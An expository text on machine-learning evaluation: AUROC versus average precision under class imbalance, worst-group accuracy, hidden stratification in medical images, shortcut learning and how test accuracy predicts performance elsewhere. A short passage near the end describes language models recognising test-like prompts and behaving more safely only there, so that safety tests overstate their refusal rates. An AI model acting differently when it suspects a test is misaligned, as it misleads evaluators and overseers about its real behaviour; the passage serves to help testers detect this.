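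Average precision depends on how many negative items rank above the positive ones. To compute it, a researcher ranks the test items from highest to lowest score, finds the precision among each positive item and all those ranked above it, and averages these precisions. It approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where recall is another name for sensitivity. A random ranking gives an average precision about equal to the prevalence.

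Baygin and colleagues simulated scores for 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then repeated each negative score 99 times. This lowered prevalence from 50% to 1% without changing the distribution of scores within each class. AUROC stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The lower value is still well above the 0.01 or so that random guessing would give at 1% prevalence.

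### The dispute over AUROC and average precision

Many researchers prefer average precision when positive cases are rare, mainly because a low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) is an influential source for this advice. At 1% prevalence there are 99 negative cases for each positive one, so a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about one false alarm per positive case. AUROC can therefore be high even when half of the alarms are wrong.

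Two papers from 2024 dispute the advice. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one positive case for every 1, 9 or 99 negative ones. Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at every ratio, but its area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. Adjusting that area for random guessing, by subtraction, division or rescaling, didn't remove the effect of prevalence, because the size of the effect depends on the classifier.

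McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that the two metrics weight improvements differently. Suppose a test set has one positive case and 999 negative ones. Moving the positive case from rank 2 to rank 1 raises AUROC by 0.001 and average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, from 0.5 to 1. Moving it from rank 101 to rank 100 also raises AUROC by 0.001 but raises average precision by only 0.0001. Average precision gives more weight to corrections near the top of the ranking, whatever the class balance. McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommend AUPRC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

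Whether a metric should favour the top of the ranking depends on its use. A laboratory that can test only a few candidate molecules needs the best ones at the top, so McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC. For early cancer screening they recommend AUROC, because missed cancers are those with low scores, and improvements at low scores barely affect AUPRC. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study on detecting a rare heart condition, chooses average precision on the grounds that screening tools operate at the top of the ranked list. That argument is strongest when a clinic can follow up only a fixed number of patients. The study also notes that average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different prevalence.

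Another objection to AUPRC is that it can be unfair to groups with lower prevalence. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% prevalence, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reorderings of the model's scores. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group but made it worse within the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence.

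Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", but add that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful. AUROC can also be noisy when there are few positive cases. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random predictions 100 times at each class ratio. At the most extreme ratios, the runs that scored above 0.5 exceeded it by up to about 0.25 on average, which is what a test set with a single positive case would give. The number of positive cases matters more than the ratio. For a model that guesses, AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.09 with 10 positive and 990 negative cases, but about 0.03 with 100 and 9,900, even though the ratio is the same.

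For a model in use, the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold are more informative than either metric, and together with the prevalence they determine the precision.

### Groups within classes and worst-group accuracy

The weighted-average formula applies to any division of the test items into groups, such as hospitals, age bands or combinations of class and background. In a subpopulation shift, the data in use contain the same groups as the training data, but in different proportions (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*).

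Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy as long as accuracy within each group stays the same.

To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. They also used two existing datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and the groups combine hair colour with gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another,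 contradicts it or does neither, and the groups combine the label with the presence of a negation word such as "never".

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 (entailment with a negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

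These results come from standard training, which fitted at least 99.9% of the training items in every group, so the problem appeared only on test items. The average is high because the smallest groups contribute little to it. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set, so a model wrong on 40% of them loses only about 0.5 points of average accuracy.

Average accuracy can also favour the wrong model. Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training with group DRO, a method that minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. When they stopped training early for both methods on Waterbirds, standard training had the higher average accuracy, 93.8% against 93.2%. But its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, compared with 86.0% for group DRO.

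Changing only the group weights can move average accuracy by many points. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that standard training on Waterbirds reaches 98.1% average accuracy when groups are weighted by their shares of the training set, 88.1% when they are weighted equally, and 70.7% on the worst group. For CelebA the figures are 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%. A paper that reports average accuracy on such a benchmark needs to state the weights.

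Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound only for the groups researchers have defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species inside the smallest Waterbirds group and found that the worst-group accuracy of most methods dropped notably, although the definitions of the four groups stayed the same.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

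Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that the data identify. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets within a class that can affect a model's performance.

Their clearest example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing a neural network's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The network's AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

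About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflects treated patients. These patients are usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. A hospital that wants the model to find new cases should expect an AUC of about 0.77, because none of those patients will have a drain yet. If all three AUCs used the same negative images, the overall figure would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, so the reported 0.87 probably comes from a somewhat different set of images or cases.

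An average can also hide lower sensitivity on rare and subtle forms of a disease. A network for detecting hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures, but 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures (in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% on the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total but about seven of the roughly 12 that the network missed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subsets:

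- Before testing, experts list the subtypes that matter and label them in the test set. This can't reveal a subtype that the experts didn't think of, and labelling every subtype is slow.
- After testing, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. This is how the chest drains came to light, but an expert can easily overlook a rare subtype.
- An algorithm clusters the images of one class by the network's internal features, and an expert inspects the clusters with very different error rates. On the chest X-rays, 84% of cases in the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, clustering didn't separate the subtypes that the researchers already knew about.

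Recorded information such as age, sex or scanner type makes a fourth check easy, but the check can't find differences that nobody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that performance can also fall because of properties of the image signal that don't appear in clinical records.

### Noise in small classes and groups

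Accuracy estimates for individual classes or groups are less precise because each contains only part of the test set. At 30% accuracy, the 95% interval is about 7 points either way for a class with 160 images, about the ObjectNet average, and about 13 points either way for a class with 50.

Chance pushes the lowest of many scores even lower. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 30% on each of 100 classes, and the test set has 50 images per class. The lowest measured accuracy will be about 15% on average, and the highest about 47%. A list of the "hardest classes" from this test would reflect only chance. The remedy is the half-and-half split suggested for ObjectNet's rooms, or wider intervals. Intervals must extend about 23 points either way to cover all 100 classes at once with 95% confidence.

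*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) makes a similar adjustment when comparing many patient subgroups, and uses Wilson's interval for each one. Unlike the normal interval, Wilson's stays between 0% and 100% and works reasonably well in small samples. For the 38 subtle hip fractures, it runs from about 76% to 96%. The network probably detects subtle fractures less often than others, but about four missed fractures are too few to show how much less often.

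The evidence of a problem can be stronger for a group with a higher score than for the group with the lowest. Suppose a model scores 60% on a group of 10 people and 70% on a group of 400, and the developer requires 80%. Adding and subtracting 1.64 standard errors, the multiplier that *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) uses for its bounds, gives a range of about 35% to 85% for the small group and about 66% to 74% for the large one. Only the large group's range is entirely below the requirement.

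Using data from other groups can reduce the noise. As *SureMap* (2024) describes, separate averages for each group are unbiased but unreliable for small groups, while the overall average is much less noisy but biased wherever groups really differ. Methods between these extremes, such as the one in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), aim to give usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 people. However, they pull the estimate for an unusual small group towards the pattern of the others, which is a drawback when the aim is to find unusual groups.

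Collecting more items from rare groups avoids this problem. An interval of 5 points either way at 80% accuracy takes about 246 items, so a random test set would need about 24,600 items to include that many from a group that makes up 1% of the population. In the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues put half of the waterbirds on land, which gave that group 642 images. If only 5% had been on land, as in the training set, the group would have had about 64 images, and the interval at 60% accuracy would have been 12 points either way instead of about 4.

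### Choosing the weights

The mix of items in a test set should be chosen to make measurement precise, and the weights in the average should match the expected use. Sagawa and colleagues separate these choices by measuring accuracy on each group of the balanced Waterbirds test set and then weighting the groups by their training shares.

Suppose the developer of the screening model can test only 1,000 people. A random sample at 5% prevalence would include about 50 sick people, giving a 95% interval for sensitivity of about ±14 points. A balanced sample of 500 sick and 500 healthy people would narrow that to about ±4 points. The developer could then calculate accuracy in use as 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 95%, or 93.25%, with an interval of about ±1.8 points, compared with ±1.6 for the random sample. The balanced sample therefore gives a much more precise estimate of sensitivity and an almost equally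 precise estimate of accuracy in use.

Precision needs the same correction. In the balanced sample, 300 of the 325 alarms are correct, or 92%. In use, only 39% will be. If the developer reports only the 92%, doctors will trust the alarms too much. If the developer also reports the sensitivity and specificity, with the number of people each was measured on, any clinic can calculate accuracy and precision for its own prevalence. Similarly, a clinic can use per-group accuracies to calculate the overall accuracy for its own mix of groups. A clinic that doesn't know its prevalence can calculate results for a range of values, or estimate the prevalence from the model's predictions on unlabelled patients.

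Accuracy at the expected class mix gives the share of cases that the model will get right, but it doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model for ovarian tumours that doctors often use with a 10% threshold, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer they treat properly. If the same ratio applied to the screening model at 5% prevalence, each missed patient would count as nine false alarms. For 10,000 people, the model's 200 missed patients and 475 false alarms would add up to 200 × 9 + 475 = 2,275 false-alarm units, compared with 4,500 for always answering "healthy" and 9,500 for referring everyone. The model is the best of the three by this measure, even though its accuracy is lower than that of always answering "healthy".

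All of these calculations reuse the per-class or per-group accuracies from the test set. If a clinic's sick patients are at an earlier stage of the disease than those in the test set, the model may find fewer than 60% of them, and changing the weights won't correct that.

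## Shortcuts: how a model scores well on cues that do not carry over

Per-class and per-group accuracies hold in a new setting only if the cues the model uses still predict the label there. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training distribution but not reliably elsewhere, such as the chest drains in the pneumothorax X-rays or the backgrounds in Waterbirds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions such as real use. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set, so it contains the same shortcuts, and a model that relies on them can still score well.

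### Why training prefers the shortcut

Suppose a model sorts photographs into two equally common classes using two cues. The object's shape points to the right class 80% of the time everywhere. The background points to the right class 95% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time elsewhere. Within each class, the two cues' errors are independent.

| Rule | ID accuracy | Accuracy elsewhere |
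|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the background | 95% | 10% |
| Best combination of both, learned from the training data | 95% | 10% |

The combination does no better because the background decides every answer. Logistic regression, for example, codes each cue as +1 or −1 according to the class it points to, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The sign of the total gives the answer and its size gives the confidence. Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. For a cue that is right with probability p, the first adjustment is proportional to (2p − 1)/2, which is 0.30 for the shape and 0.45 for the background. The background's weight therefore grows faster from the first step.

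The weights settle at ln(p / (1 − p)), or 1.39 for the shape and 2.94 for the background. When the cues disagree, the background outweighs the shape, so the shape affects only the model's confidence. The model gives its answer a probability of 98.7% when the cues agree and 82.6% when they disagree. Elsewhere, the cues agree on 26% of photographs. The model's confidence on these is still 98.7%, but only 31% of its answers are right.

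A training run that ignored the background would look like a failure, because its average loss would be 0.50 instead of 0.16. More training data from the same source would only bring the weights closer to 1.39 and 2.94, but data from the other setting would help. If a share s of all cases come from that setting, following the background gives the right answer in (95 − 85s)% of cases. This falls below 80%, the accuracy of ignoring the background, when s exceeds about 18%. Below that share, following the background is more accurate, even when the model is in use.

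In this example, the background supplies information that the shape lacks. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) lists this as one of two standard explanations for shortcuts. The other is that neural networks tend to learn simple cues, and a background colour is simpler than a shape. Neither explains why models use the background when the shape always determines the label and is easy to learn.

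In one experiment, researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The digits alone were enough to separate the two classes perfectly in training. The researchers then added one number to each image to represent a background colour. This colour matched the correct class in a certain share of the training images and the wrong class in every test image. As that share rose from 50% to 100%, test accuracy fell steadily.

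Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to two kinds of skew in the training data, geometric and statistical. Geometric skew matters because a classifier needs larger weights to fit many images by shape than to fit a few, and standard training tends towards small weights. The classifier can keep its weights small by using the background for most images and the shape for the exceptions. Statistical skew matters because training stops after a finite time. If the shape is always right and the background is right 95% of the time, the background's weight levels off near 1.47, half the log-odds of 2.94. The shape's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, so the background still affects the classifier's score when an ordinary training run ends. In this simplest case the shape always outweighs the background, and the answers change only if the background cue is stronger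 in use than it was in training.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

When the shortcut gives the best in-distribution accuracy, every well-run training procedure will learn it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The marks can reflect information that the rest of the photograph lacks, so the most accurate model for the training data has to use them. But the marks will be absent when the model is helping to make the diagnosis.

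Their paper is mainly about a different problem, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that have about the same test accuracy but behave differently on other distributions. Their simplest example is a standard model of epidemics with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. More early data of this kind would not show which forecast is right.

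D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on about 300 million other images. They tested all the copies on ObjectNet and on ImageNet images that software had corrupted. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

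| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the ResNet-50 scores on pixelated images follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 copies should be about 11 points apart. Their ImageNet scores gave little indication of which copies would do better on the pixelated images. The spread depends heavily on the shift, and on ObjectNet the copies' scores varied only about twice as much as on the same classes in ImageNet. Copies with similar scores can still give different answers, and on average two copies gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images.

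McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a much wider spread in a language task. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MultiNLI's sentence-inference task, changing only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MultiNLI items.

They then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple word matching fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The copies' accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%. A model that answers "follows" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first gets all of them wrong. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023)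 reports that the copies that did relatively well on such pairs used syntax, while the others mostly ignored word order.

The medical evidence in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is more mixed. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed. The AUC varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The performance of ten copies of a model for skin conditions also varied within individual skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of that variation.

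Retraining the model with several random seeds and testing every copy on shifted data helps tell the two problems apart. If all the copies fail in the same way, the training data probably favour the shortcut, and the developer needs different data. If only some fail, the developer can pick a better copy without losing test accuracy, but needs labelled data from outside the training distribution to find it.

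### Tumour detection at an unseen hospital

The spread is particularly wide on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from breast cancer patients. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, includes a version that tests models on a new hospital. The model has to predict whether a patch of a lymph-node slide, 96 pixels square, contains tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The slides come from five hospitals, and the OOD test patches come from one that is absent from the training set. Colours vary between hospitals because they stain and scan their slides differently.

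Miller and colleagues trained a wide range of networks on this dataset. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the unseen hospital. A hospital choosing among these models by ID accuracy could not tell an accurate one from one that does no better than chance.

They used R² to measure how well ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight-line fit to ID accuracy explains. Both accuracies were rescaled.

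| Training method | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With colour changes that imitate other hospitals' slides | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging ten runs of each model barely changed the first figure, so the random seed alone does not explain the spread. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce it either. Randomly changing the colours of the training images, a form of data augmentation, reduced the spread considerably and raised average OOD accuracy. This suggests that many models were relying on colours specific to images from the hospitals they had trained on. Individual runs still differed widely. The augmented models all had fairly high ID accuracy, and Miller and colleagues caution that the close relationship might not hold for weaker ones.

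Some of the spread may come from the test set. Camelyon17 has only 50 slides, ten from the unseen hospital, and patches from one slide resemble each other. If the correlation between a model's results on patches from the same slide is 0.3, the thousands of test patches give no more precision than 33 independent patches would. At 75% accuracy, the 95% interval would extend about 15 percentage points either way. Miller and colleagues simulated this problem with CIFAR-10 by building test sets from a few images, each altered in many ways. R² was much lower when the test sets contained few distinct images.

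### Pneumonia and the hospital behind the X-ray

The Camelyon17 experiments don't identify the cue that each model used. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, came closer with chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. They trained the same type of network on NIH data, Mount Sinai data or both, with no patient's images in both the training and test data. The table shows the AUC on each test set.

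| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the individual systems. The pooled AUC is higher because it also compares patients from different systems. In about 73% of the pairs it compares, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital system, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gets all of these pairs right. It also gets half credit for the 25% of pairs from the same system, so its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

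The network could easily have learned such a rule. A network trained to identify the hospital system was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of the influential parts of the image highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

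To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the inflated score, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, with half the patients from each hospital system. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the share of cases from each system varied.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both systems together | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
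| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis. Because the researchers changed only the prevalence, this is strong evidence that the model used the shortcut. The fall in the Indiana column is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and each of its AUCs has a 95% interval of about 0.09 either way. In the first experiment, the model trained on both systems also had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. Pooling the data therefore did not clearly harm the model, but it made the internal score a poor predictor of external performance.

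Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

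### COVID-19 and the limits of an external test

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from published figures and websites, with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. Their second came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals and 96,270 negative X-rays from a single hospital. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

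The networks trained on the first dataset scored high on held-out X-rays from it but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish data also scored high on X-rays from their own dataset and low on outside X-rays, although that dataset looked much better matched. Simpler networks had the same gap. The gap also remained when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely cause.

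DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues in three ways:

- Saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows and image edges.
- A generative network learned to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it often changed the markers and borders too.
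- The researchers edited the images directly. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had much less effect.

The third experiment is the most convincing because it changes one cue and measures the result, while a saliency map shows only where to look. But the million-fold change comes from one pair of images, so it doesn't measure the average effect.

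An external test can also miss a shortcut that both datasets share. The networks could identify the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new hospitals as well as in the original ones, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the models' performance. The measured drop supports attributing about half of the performance to cues that didn't transfer. They infer that the shared cues account for some of the rest, but did not measure how much each contributed.

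Some shortcuts are easier to rule out in advance. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each detect one kind of difference, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result rules out only the cues that the classifiers detect, so this test would not have revealed the markers or the patients' positions.

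### Shortcuts in models trained on broad data

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, train on far more varied data than a hospital classifier. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in these models by collecting questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and keeping those that people judged to involve a misleading cue. For example, a model may answer that the weather is rainy because someone in bright sunshine is holding an umbrella. For each question, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was 30 points less accurate with the cue.

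On these questions, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The selection exaggerates the gap, particularly for GPT-4o, because the test consists of questions it got wrong. Some questions also pass the 30-point filter by chance, since a model that is right half the time with or without the cue will show such a drop in about 13% of cases. The more neutral comparison uses the newly generated images that contain the cue, on which the models scored 23% to 51%.

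Fine-tuning one model on generated images with misleading cues raised its accuracy on unseen shortcuts from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 percentage points. A cue that misleads on a selected test may still be useful most of the time. The background, for example, was useful when fewer than 18% of cases came from the new setting.

### When the test itself is the cue

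With language models, the test setting can become a cue. Test prompts often have recognisable features, such as an invented company, a tidy problem with one right answer or a tool that returns implausibly clean data. Fomin could usually identify a prompt's source dataset from a language model's internal activations, so this information is available inside the model. If training rewards careful behaviour mostly in settings that look like tests, a model may learn to behave carefully when it sees those features. Suppose it refuses 99% of dangerous requests that look like tests and 90% of the others. A safety test made up of prompts that look like tests will then show a 99% refusal rate. Testers need to measure both how well the model can tell test conversations from ordinary ones and how much its behaviour changes when the same request appears with and without the signs of a test. A model that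 can tell them apart does not necessarily act on the difference. Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test gives only a lower bound on its ability to recognise one, because it can recognise a test without writing so.

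## How well ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

On many datasets, all models lose accuracy when the data changes, but they stay in nearly the same order, and each model's loss is predictable from its test score. Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line". Across many models, OOD accuracy is close to a linear function of ID accuracy on a rescaled axis. The pattern doesn't always hold, and models with equal test scores can differ widely at a new hospital, as the tumour detectors did. Developers who deploy the model with the best test score are relying on this pattern, often without checking that it holds for their data.

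### Over 3,000 models and a rescaled axis

In each experiment, Miller and colleagues trained models on data from one distribution, then measured each model's accuracy on a test set from that distribution (ID) and on one from a second distribution (OOD). They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. In total they trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks.

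A straight line fits these points much better when both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy a, written Φ⁻¹(a), is the number z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with probability a. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% have probits of 0, 1 and 2.

Accuracies on the old and new test sets, plotted as percentages, can't follow one straight line over their whole range. The line fitted to the rebuilt CIFAR-10 scores predicts 0% for a model that scored 43% on the old images, although guessing would give 10%. The probit scale has no upper or lower limit, and it spreads out the accuracies near 100%, where one more point removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

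If the line has slope 1 and intercept −0.5, a model with 90% ID accuracy has an ID probit of 1.28 and a predicted OOD probit of 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78. That corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 78%.

| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 0.5 | OOD accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.02 | 51% | 19 points |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63% | 17 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% | 12 points |
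| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% | 8 points |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 97% | 2 points |

Raising in-distribution accuracy from 90% to 95% raises out-of-distribution accuracy by nine points, even though the slope on the probit scale is 1. A very similar pattern appeared on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, where PyramidNet lost far fewer points of accuracy than ResNet-110 or the random-features model, but all three lost between 0.45 and 0.47 on the probit scale.

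The table below gives R² on the probit scale for some of the shifts that Miller and colleagues studied.

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
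| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-generated objects | The same with other lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

They also varied model size, training algorithm settings, training length and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.2, all these changes moved models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99. More data of the same kind therefore raised OOD accuracy, but only by as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicted.

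The wildlife results are much less regular. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on wildlife photographs, and the second group scattered widely around its line. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, there was no precise trend. With random noise added to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. Accuracy on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a model, doesn't follow a line either, because ordinary training gives almost no protection against them even when ID accuracy is high.

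### A Gaussian model of the trend

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which such a line appears. An input x is a list of d numbers, and there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs of class y follow a normal distribution centred at yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the d numbers by weights θ, adds the results and answers according to the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

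ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, θ·μ is the sum of the products of weights and centre, and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probit of the accuracy is therefore the distance from the class centre to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations.

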